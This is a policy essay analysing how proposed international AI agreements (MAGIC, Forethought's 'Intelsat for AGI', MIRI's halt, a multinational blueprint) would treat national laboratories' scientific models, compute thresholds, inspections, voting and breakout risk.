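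Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors can count them. But inspectors can't tell from a count what the chips are doing. A machine with 10,000 chips, the size of Argonne's planned Equinox, could perform all the operations needed to train the European weather model in about 17 minutes at full speed. For the rest of the year, it could be used for work on proteins and plasmas, or for one general-purpose model. Staff could switch between these uses by loading a different program and different data, whereas a country that diverted fuel from one of the 1946 plan's safe reactors would have needed years to make a bomb.

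A rule for AI can still separate safe models from dangerous ones after training, at least in easy cases such as weather, but it can't separate the computers in the same way. An agreement would have to limit the computers' size or monitor what laboratories run on them. Either would mean outside control over the machines that governments have usually been most careful to keep for themselves.

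## What draft agreements would let national laboratories do

None of the detailed drafts for a joint project or a halt exempts national laboratories as institutions. The drafters mostly had AI companies in mind, so a laboratory would have to work out what is legal from compute thresholds, definitions and a few promises about narrow AI. Forethought's draft would barely affect today's scientific models. A 2025 proposal for a worldwide halt would, by default, forbid new models as large as the biggest biology models.

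### MAGIC and narrow AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Its members would forbid everyone else to train models above a compute limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. The paper also suggests that national authorities audit training runs above a lower threshold. A follow-up, *Taking control* (2023), keeps the monopoly and the compute limit.

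Hausenloy and colleagues promise that narrow systems "would remain unaffected" and give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples, but don't define "narrow". The proposal therefore has one test based on size and another based on purpose. In 2023 the two rarely conflicted, because specialised models were small. Today a protein model can be too large under the first test and exempt under the second, and Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify which should prevail.

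The draft agreements are lenient on smaller models because such models take "supervised actions, not autonomous ones", so people can control them. That describes a tumour detector well but not an autonomous laboratory, where AI may choose experiments all night without anyone approving each one.

Enforcement relies heavily on cloud companies, which would refuse to run oversized training jobs for their customers. National laboratories mostly run their own computers, so this method would miss them. Members would also control the supply of AI chips, but the laboratories already have many. The proposal leaves detailed legal rules for later, and a negotiator could probably cover the laboratories by placing a direct obligation on governments.

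MAGIC would also do science itself. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be narrow scientific systems, such as an extension of AlphaFold, and want all members to share them. A national laboratory would get useful models but also face a powerful competitor in its own field. The laboratory might instead become part of MAGIC, since the proposal allows a network of fewer than ten laboratories in place of a single site.

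### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought named its draft treaty "Intelsat for AGI" after the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The treaty would require members to get approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP and to accept oversight to verify that the run doesn't give the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D".

The oversight applies only above the threshold, so a laboratory could train a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP without telling anyone, even if the model were designed to do AI research. In Forethought's summary of the proposal, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. The treaty text is less strict, and it would take legal precedence over the summary.

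No scientific model discussed so far comes close to 10^27 FLOP. If a laboratory wanted to exceed that threshold, a model trained only on crystal structures would easily pass the test on automating AI research, but a scientific agent might fail it, because an agent that writes software, runs it on a supercomputer and learns from the results has many of the skills of an AI researcher. Such agents are a goal of both Genesis and China's major project. The draft doesn't specify how overseers would decide what counts as "meaningful" automation. Approval of a member's training run is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently grant or refuse it alone.

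The draft has no rule on fine-tuning. Suppose a company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and a laboratory trains it further with 2 × 10^26. The two runs total more than 10^27 FLOP, but the laboratory's own run is well below the threshold. The draft doesn't specify whether to add them. It also has no rule on running agents and no limit on how many chips a laboratory may own.

### A halt with exemptions

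In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt instead of a joint project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement. A globally monitored AI project could follow later, since creating one is among the suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions.

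The draft treats training and chips as follows:

- Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government must report the run in advance and get approval.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the run has an exemption.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, must be in a monitored facility within 120 days.

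MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these numbers and compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The full text lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered clusters. National laboratories could keep their machines in place, but would have to update a register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A country that withdrew from the agreement would have to hand over or disable all its covered clusters, including those it used only for science.

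Article VIII, one of two articles that mention scientific work, permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided that it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. The limits on training still apply, so a chemist could freely study better ways to model molecules but would need permission to train a large model that used them.

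Article IV lets the agreement's technical body authorise training runs above the limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A protein model might qualify as medical technology, but a plasma model would need the director-general to judge it safe.

The United States and China could each veto an exemption. Both have laboratories to protect, so each would have a reason to approve the other's harmless projects. Japan and Germany would initially have no veto to bargain with, so RIKEN and Jülich would depend on the goodwill of the US and Chinese governments.

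Article VIII also restricts some work that national laboratories do now. It covers research into more efficient AI chips, chip manufacturing and ways to spread AI training across unmonitored sites. The technical body could allow some of this research under supervision and prohibit the rest. Semiconductors are one of the six priority domains of Genesis, and next-generation computing is a field of joint work with Japan. For a laboratory with a large semiconductor program, this article might matter more than the limits on training.

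### Inspectors and secret data

For a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the government must give the technical body access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the US and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

Scher and colleagues include safeguards for secrets. Staff would view the data under supervision, at the laboratory if necessary, and a log would record their access. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. The commentary lists health records, trade secrets and classified data among the material these rules should protect.

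These safeguards might satisfy a hospital or a fusion company but not a nuclear weapons laboratory, because a Chinese inspector who read American warhead data under supervision would still learn what it contained. DOE can share Restricted Data only under a formal agreement with the other government, and Congress seems very unlikely to accept one with China. If the laboratory refuses access, the technical body may refuse to allow the run.

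Copies of the model raise the same difficulty, since a model trained on secret records may reproduce them. The draft would let the technical body test a model at the laboratory's own monitored facility, which is safer than sending it elsewhere. However, the body would have to pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments, so a British or French weapons laboratory would risk revealing secrets to both.

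Article VII allows more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, partly because armies and intelligence agencies would otherwise object. This exception covers chip monitoring, but Article IV has no matching one for approving training runs. A weapons laboratory could avoid the worst intrusion only by keeping each run below 10^22 FLOP. By the formula given earlier, that is enough to train a model with a billion weights on about 1.6 trillion tokens, which should cover many of the fast approximations that laboratories use in place of slow simulations.

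Drafters could extend the lighter treatment to training runs, but other governments would then have to trust that a large run on secret data was really about plutonium. Article VII partly addresses this problem by letting the technical body restrict the numerical precision of chips. A machine limited to 64-bit arithmetic could still simulate warheads but would be poorly suited to training models. The article also allows limits on the speed of connections between chips, which would be much worse for the laboratory because large simulations exchange data constantly.

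### How long a training run takes

The time a computer needs to reach a threshold is

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves in practice. Take 100,000 chips, the number planned for Solstice, and assume a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation. The machine then performs 9 × 10^19 useful operations a second. It reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 11,000 seconds, or three hours, and 10^27 in about 129 days.

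| Machine | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100 chips | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 24,000 chips, as in JUPITER | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 29 hours | 3.3 years |
| 100,000 chips, as planned for Solstice | 2 minutes | 19 minutes | 3 hours | 129 days |

The first row follows Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation and call this realistic but optimistic. The second row is based on 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the times for the two larger machines.

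The 16-chip limit makes sense given these numbers, because an unmonitored cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned amount of computation. A large national laboratory could reach it in an afternoon. The draft's rules for surprise inspections give a country up to 24 hours to admit inspectors, by which time the laboratory's machine could have finished several illegal runs. Monitoring at such a site therefore has to be continuous. Under Forethought's threshold, overseers would have months to notice a run that occupied the whole machine.

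MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the 10^22 FLOP threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. But a laboratory with 100,000 chips could cross it during a software test.

### Where existing scientific models fall

Scientists have already trained biology models larger than the halt would allow. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a protein model with 98 billion weights, trained with over 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, works on DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that the larger version has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The usual formula gives

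6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is only an estimate, because the formula comes from text models and Evo 2 has a different internal design.

| Model | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) | If someone trained it anew under the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Weather | At most about 10^22 | At or below the approval threshold |
| Evo 2, small version | DNA | About 10^23 (estimate) | Needs approval |
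| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | About 6 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| ESM3 | Proteins | Just over 10^24 | Banned without an exemption |
| Evo 2, large version | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 (estimate) | Banned without an exemption |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | About 3 × 10^24 | Banned |

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the figure for xTrimoPGLM-100B, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap trained in 2023.

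According to MIRI, a run at 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. The larger Genesis awards average about $13 million, so the ban would apply to projects that an ordinary research grant could pay for. A slightly larger successor to the weather model would also cross the approval threshold, and American and Chinese inspectors would then have to visit the European centre's training site, in Bologna or elsewhere.

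None of this work would come near Forethought's threshold soon. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. Training compute for the largest models has since grown more slowly, roughly doubling each year between xTrimoPGLM-100B in 2023 and Evo 2 in 2025. At that pace, a biology model would reach 10^27 FLOP in the mid-2030s.

### Four things a laboratory might want to do

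| Activity | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a protein model the size of ESM3 | Unclear: over the suggested cap, but narrow | Allowed | Banned without an exemption |
| Fine-tune an open general model on laboratory data | No separate rule, probably allowed below the cap | No rule | Free below 10^22 FLOP, approval up to 10^23, then banned for models that predate the agreement |
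| Train a general model for laboratory use | Allowed below the cap, with audits above a lower threshold | Allowed below 10^27 FLOP; above it, needs approval and oversight on AI research | Approval from 10^22 FLOP and only with approved methods, banned above 10^24 |
| Run agents | No clear rule | No rule | Allowed with existing models on monitored chips, but not for prohibited AI research |

The rules on fine-tuning could matter more to laboratories than the main ban, because so many scientific models start from general ones. Adapting a 30-billion-weight model to 10 billion tokens of laboratory reports takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would not restrict. Shanghai AI Laboratory's additional training for Intern-S1 took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit Scher and colleagues propose for further training of older models. Small laboratories could therefore continue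 much as now, while the most ambitious Chinese scientific models would need an exemption.

A stricter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would require states to ban the civilian and military development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. It has no exemption for narrow systems, so a laboratory would have to delete its copy of Evo 2. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so read literally, the cap would miss most modern AI training, which uses lower precision. Scher and colleagues avoid this loophole by counting either 16-bit equivalents or all operations, whichever is higher.

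### Why compute can't separate science from frontier work

Processing a letter of DNA takes as much computation as processing a fragment of a sentence. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* calls Evo 2 similar in scale to the most powerful language models. That was an exaggeration, since MIRI reports that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, but Evo 2 is similar in scale to somewhat smaller general models.

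A training compute limit that allowed Evo 2 but blocked DeepSeek-V3 would have to lie between about 2.2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The next DNA model could easily use more compute than that, and a better-designed general model could match DeepSeek-V3's capabilities with less. If either happened, no compute threshold could separate the two kinds of model.

Regulators could also consider the training data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this the first compute threshold in force. President Trump later revoked the order. The order applied more scrutiny to biological models, while the draft agreements would apply less. Both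 approaches can make sense, because a model that couldn't take over the world might still help someone design a pathogen. Because of this risk, the Evo 2 team excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. Brixi and colleagues found that the model was then poor at predicting how mutations affect proteins from human viruses.

The word "primarily" was also a problem. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could include every known protein sequence in its training data and still avoid the lower threshold, because most of the data would be text. An exemption for mainly scientific models could cover general models too. More than half of Intern-S1's additional training data came from scientific sources, but it is still a language model that can reason about many subjects, so a laboratory could present such a model as scientific and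 use it for almost anything.

Scientific work can also improve general AI. Evo 2 uses a new architecture that trains up to 1.3 times as fast as a highly optimised transformer on long DNA sequences and up to three times as fast on very long ones. Long sequences are also common in text and code, so the same idea might help a language model. Under the draft halt, inspectors would check that any run above 10^22 FLOP used only techniques on an approved list. A new architecture for DNA would probably have to be added to that list first, and the technical body would have to judge whether it was progress in biology or in AI, though it could reasonably be both.

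### The drafters' replies

The drafters know that compute is a crude measure. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can be sure what a general model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. Compute can be estimated before training, and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds for similar reasons but notes that the speed of the connections between chips also affects what a cluster can train.

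This is a good argument for a limit on general models. It is weaker for a model trained only on DNA, since we can be fairly confident in advance that it won't learn to write software. The draft halt partly allows for this. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors use compute only to choose which runs to review, then judge what a run is for from its code and data. That is a much better test than compute alone, but it requires a laboratory to open its data to foreign inspectors to prove that its work is harmless. Above 10^24 FLOP, any run is illegal, even for a DNA model, unless the technical body grants an exemption.

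A second reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, threefold each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a general model that now takes 10^27 FLOP to train would need about 1.2 × 10^25 in four years, and JUPITER could train it in about two weeks instead of more than three years. The drafters would therefore restrict research that reduces the compute needed to train general AI, and let the technical body change the thresholds. Forethought also wants adjustable thresholds, as do Hausenloy and colleagues.

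As compute thresholds fell, they would cover more scientific models, even though those models had not become more dangerous. If Forethought's project cut its threshold to a third each year, the threshold would reach the compute used to train Evo 2 in five to six years. The project's treaty has no exemption for science. One is hardly necessary at 10^27 FLOP, but laboratories would be wise to ask for one before signing.

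MIRI accepts that setting the threshold too low would give up much value, but it prefers to err on that side because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. It also points to the exemptions and to the continued use of older models, even those trained with far more compute than the new limits allow. The draft sets no deadline for the technical body to decide on exemptions, and a laboratory team that waits a year for permission may lose its staff and its place in the queue for the computer.

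The reply on agents is the least satisfactory. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warn that if someone trains a model that can substantially automate AI development, an agreement would also have to control how people run models. Models have improved much since then, and agents can now write much of the code for training a new one. Inspectors might therefore want to monitor what a laboratory's agents do, and the drafters admit it is unclear how hard that would be.

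## What national programs would do to a joint project

A joint project would need chips, electricity, data and people who can train large models, and national laboratories have some of each. Few proposals settle whether the project would take these over or leave them where they are. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (2024), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage lists whether a "CERN for AI" would consolidate existing AI development or work alongside it as one of the open design choices.

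### Four possible arrangements

A laboratory could be exempt and stay separate from the project, keep working under a licence and accept inspectors, become a user of the project's models, or be absorbed into the project. No proposal compares all four options, so the table is an inference from the drafts and from how governments treat their laboratories now.

| Arrangement | Chips and data | Weights | Staff | Who gains most | How it would probably fail |
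|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt and separate | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory | Governments with large programs | A member resumes frontier work on its own machines |
| Licensed and inspected | Laboratory, under monitoring | Laboratory, but inspectors may test them | Laboratory | Members that distrust each other | Inspection costs too much or exposes secrets |
| User of the project's models | Project has the training chips, laboratory keeps its data and smaller machines | Project, perhaps with copies in member countries | Frontier staff at the project, scientists at home | Members that could not build a frontier model | The project withholds a model, or a copy leaks |
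| Absorbed | Project | Project | Project | Whoever controls the project | Science loses its computing time, or a government keeps a secret program |

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026) comes closest to proposing an exemption. The project would have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and also aim at AI that can automate AI research, design chips or produce something like an engineered pathogen. A very large climate model would meet the first condition but not the second. A laboratory would still need permission to train it under the stricter version of the plan. The looser version would require no permits and would ban only models with the forbidden abilities.

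The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is a strict form of licensing. The laboratory keeps everything it has, but other governments can veto how the laboratory uses it. A laboratory that waits a year for each permit will ask its own government for exceptions, and a government with weapons laboratories will be tempted to grant them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the user arrangement in most detail, as part of a plan for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train the frontier models. Members could send questions to a model that stays at the partnership's data centre, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would fine-tune the model and offer it to local users. A national laboratory would be an obvious candidate for a licence, though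 Belfield doesn't name one.

Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Someone would have to check that licence holders didn't copy the weights or fine-tune dangerous abilities into them. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly better than it is, because a power station uses up its fuel and needs more, whereas a laboratory could run its copy of a model indefinitely.

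Belfield's plan ends with the partnership absorbing other developers. The partnership would get the newest AI chips first, and eventually perhaps all of them, without a ban on other developers. When it moved on to the next generation, it would sell or transfer its old chips to licensed bodies in member countries. Most scientific AI needs few enough chips to manage with used ones, but DOE would find it harder to justify a machine like Solstice if it had to wait for another organisation's old chips.

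### What the project would lose

The laboratories' chips matter far more to some versions of the project than to others, and most to one without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a project for "bridge powers", meaning countries with considerable talent, data and computing that can't keep up with the frontier alone. Under this plan, the Oxford blueprint, whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, these countries would form a partnership that competes with American and Chinese developers and has no monopoly.

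The blueprint's main argument is that these countries otherwise have two bad options. If they adopt American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut them off or change the terms. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Sharing the work makes sense because training a model costs the same however many countries use it, although the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that these figures are rough.

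National scientific computers make up much of the capacity the plan expects to pool. It counts JUPITER, its planned French counterpart Alice Recoque, the EU's AI factories and five gigafactories. The plan puts the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion, roughly what it projects one leading cluster will cost in 2028. It expected the gigafactories by 2027, which now looks optimistic because the EU opened its call only in July 2026. The plan also assumes that American companies will keep selling Europe the chips.

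In October 2025, known AI clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had the computing power of about 79,000 H100 chips, according to the blueprint. The American figure was 1,079,000 and the Chinese figure 231,000. JUPITER alone has about 24,000 chips of similar power, equal to about 30% of the non-US G7 total and 2% of the American one. If Germany kept JUPITER for climate models and plasma physics, a bridge-power project would therefore lose a substantial share of its potential computing power.

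A US-led project could more easily leave the American laboratories their machines, because doing so would barely slow it. Belfield expected that a training run of 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power. Solstice's 100,000 newer chips would provide at most about 2% of that computing power, and its 200 megawatts would be 4% of the electricity.

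Researchers may be harder to replace than chips. The blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The bridge powers could probably recruit fewer of them than this suggests, because the count includes Europeans and Canadians who now work for American companies and might not want to return. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for frontier research. Losing a few hundred of them to a national laboratory could hurt a joint project more than losing the laboratory's chips.

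Unlike AI companies, the weapons laboratories also have long experience of keeping secrets from other states. In 2024, Belfield judged that no AI company could reliably stop even criminal gangs or disloyal employees from stealing its weights. Proper protection might mean working in windowless rooms, undergoing intrusive vetting and needing permission to travel to conferences, which many AI researchers would hate. Staff at Los Alamos and Livermore already accept such rules. A US-led project might therefore want the laboratories more for their security staff and secure buildings than for their computers.

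### Data that stays at home

Abecassis and colleagues count pooled domain data as one of the partnership's three main assets, along with computing and talent. They accept that most of the data behind frontier models is already public, but data that experts have labelled or corrected is expensive to produce, and members could share that cost. Members could also contribute their own datasets and offer companies preferential access to models in return for company data.

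Data sharing is the part of the blueprint that least matches what countries do now. Even the United States and Japan had not settled how to share important data when they signed their agreement. The blueprint's partial answer is federated learning, which a French computing agency and the University of Bristol are developing together. Each centre trains the shared model on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes to the weights, so the data stays on site.

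Belfield cites an experiment in which a small language model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train with federated learning. The method also doesn't make secret data safe to use, so a joint project would have to exclude warhead records.

The project could probably build a frontier model without most laboratory data. But if laboratories withheld their measurements, the project's models would be worse at physics and chemistry, and so less useful for science. Governments would then have a better reason to keep funding national models. No proposal discusses this effect, but it would probably make the division between the project and the laboratories permanent.

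### A supplier that needs two thirds of the votes

If the joint project took over frontier development, laboratories that now use models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would have to get new ones from the project. Forethought's Intelsat plan is detailed enough to show what could happen to an American weapons laboratory that wanted a new model.

The plan allocates votes by equity. The United States has 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% is for all countries that comply with the rules, and buyers outside the founding group can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may buy equity but can't vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but deploying a model needs two thirds.

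If every share carries a vote and countries buy all of the 23%, the United States has 52% of the votes, well short of what it needs, and all the founders together have 67%, which is just enough. If the other eight founders held equal shares of about 1.9%, losing any one of their votes would cut the total to about 65%. New Zealand, which has kept nuclear-armed ships out of its ports since the 1980s, could then block a model for Los Alamos unless a country outside the founding group voted for it.

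The result depends heavily on who votes. The draft doesn't specify whether shares without a voting owner count towards the total, and is unclear about whether countries that comply but haven't joined can vote.

| Shares that count | US share of the votes | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | No |
| All except the 23% | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% | Yes, barely |
| Only the founders' shares | 52 ÷ 67 = 77.6% | Yes |

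Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would then need the support of five other founding members however the votes were counted. Its draft treaty text omits this safeguard, so under that text the United States could approve the model alone in two of the three cases.

American officials might avoid the vote by arguing that a model is "deployed" only once, and that adding a laboratory as a customer afterwards is an ordinary decision. They could win a vote on an ordinary decision alone if all shares counted, and even more easily if some did not. But a weapons laboratory would probably want the weights on its own classified computer, as Los Alamos has had with OpenAI's o3. Under the summary, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of them would have to agree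 to decrypt the model. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, so a laboratory that used the model remotely could lose access during a dispute.

Forethought designed these limits to stop the United States from seizing control of AGI, and exempting weapons laboratories would weaken them greatly. An American president would probably still ask for an exemption. Forethought also intends Washington to make the day-to-day decisions. If these included prices and places in the queue for computing time, allied laboratories such as RIKEN in Japan and Jülich in Germany would depend on American goodwill, just as Los Alamos depended on the allies for its model.

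### Why leave the laboratories outside

The most practical reason for a narrow monopoly is that governments would be more likely to sign. Forethought thinks companies would accept one more easily because they could still do profitable research outside the project. The same reasoning seems to apply to laboratories and the ministries that fund them. DOE would object much less to losing the right to build an AI researcher than to losing its fusion models.

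A narrow monopoly would also give outsiders less reason to race, because countries that already benefited from advanced AI would have less need to build a rival industry and more to lose from a confrontation. Forethought adds that some AI abilities are useful even when a rival has them, such as finding treaties both sides would prefer. Some scientific AI, such as a better model of the climate or of a tumour, would threaten nobody, but a model of explosives might.

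Leaving laboratories outside would also avoid disrupting research while the project develops its services for scientists. A new international body will probably take years to match the service scientists get from their own laboratory's computing centre, and some experiments can't wait that long. This is a good argument for a long transition, but not necessarily for a permanent exemption.

The argument I find hardest to weigh is that national laboratories would be a check on the project's power.

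Belfield accepts that a single partnership would concentrate power, reducing "perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and could stifle different approaches to building AI. National laboratories' scientific models would be much less capable than the project's frontier models. But the laboratories could still employ people who understand the technology well enough to notice if the project was misleading its members, and who could start a rival if it abused its position. However, a government would need the same people and machines to break the agreement, and no proposal has found a way to make laboratories strong enough to restrain the project without also making them strong enough to compete with it.

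### The risk of breakout

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that if countries keep their chips during a halt, there would be too little time to stop a country that violated it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The proposal still lets countries keep them for safe uses, and relies on monitoring and enforcement.

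Existing machines also weaken the protection a notice period gives. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers how much notice a country should give before withdrawing.

 

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a four-month notice period, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months. A country whose laboratory already had 100,000 suitable chips could skip construction and finish a run of 10^27 FLOP about four months after the notice expired, based on the earlier estimate.

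*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this danger changes with time. In the model, two countries pause frontier development, and the one that is six months behind considers advancing in secret. If it started when the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so it would need only 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

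Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive without costing more than the agreement is worth. Let C be the value of cooperating, R the value of an open race and T the value of a successful breakout. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average and the other side has w months to respond, it catches a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

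Each country will pay for monitoring only if

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring. Gan sets C at 2.5, R at 1, T at 3.2 and η at 27. Both conditions can then hold only while w is at least 6.9 months, and the catch-up time falls below that in the nineteenth month. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

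The numbers are illustrative, and Gan has no evidence for the values that countries place on winning. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it has two implications for laboratories that Gan does not draw. The first is that limiting the growth of exempt machines could matter as much as limiting their size. If a joint project took over the companies' chips, the laboratories might own most of the chips that remained under national control, and every new scientific supercomputer would shorten the time needed to catch up.

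Secrecy is the other problem. With Gan's numbers, raising the cost of monitoring by about 75% would prevent an agreement even on the first day. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm from revealing secrets to a rival. For a nuclear weapons laboratory, that harm could easily exceed the cost of the resources.

National laboratories could cause problems for a joint project even if their government never planned a breakout. Staff who kept improving a scientific agent's programming ability could gradually end up doing frontier work, and their ministry might prefer not to ask what else the agent could do. Forethought worries that someone could fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and a classified laboratory is an obvious place to suspect.

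A joint project that keeps developing AI can probably tolerate larger exempt laboratories than a halt can, provided it stays well ahead of them. If a laboratory with 100,000 chips broke out, it would struggle to overtake a project that was still advancing with millions. Under a halt, the same laboratory might take the lead just by resuming work.

### Allies and rivals

The user arrangement looks workable among allies. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and in which each partner's tier determines how much technology it receives and how soon. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also suggests tiered membership for its European laboratory, partly to protect sensitive technology. A close ally's laboratory might get the weights of a new model, while a more distant partner's could only send it questions. Allies would still quarrel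 over access and money, but they would have less reason to treat each other's physics laboratories as a military threat.

Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of espionage and AI's military uses. Rivals have shared CERN and ITER, but neither produces anything a member could copy onto a disk and use against the others.

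The most developed plan for a US–China deal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, keeps the two countries' programs separate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises its terms. Each country would regulate its own companies, publish how it trains frontier models and let the other verify its conduct. The group opposes a monopoly, so its plan has several developers reach similar abilities. To discourage breakout, each side would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both would build their new data centres in third countries, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

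For national laboratories, this would be licensing with an unusually severe penalty. DOE could keep its scientists and data, but Beijing might be able to disable DOE's newest supercomputer. Congress would almost certainly object if that machine also simulated warheads. The group gives something like its plan a 5–20% chance of happening.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan has no decision-making procedures. That would be a serious gap in a dispute over a laboratory. If China described a large training run as plasma research and American inspectors disagreed, someone would have to decide whether the run could continue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that neither government has any institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier models, so it is uncertain who would argue the case.

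Current diplomacy is much less ambitious. After President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments planned a dialogue on AI risks. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on safety at home. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain an exchange of technical practices and not cover export controls or access to American models. On those terms, Chinese laboratories could not use a shared frontier model, and any US–China agreement would have to exempt both countries' laboratories or license them.
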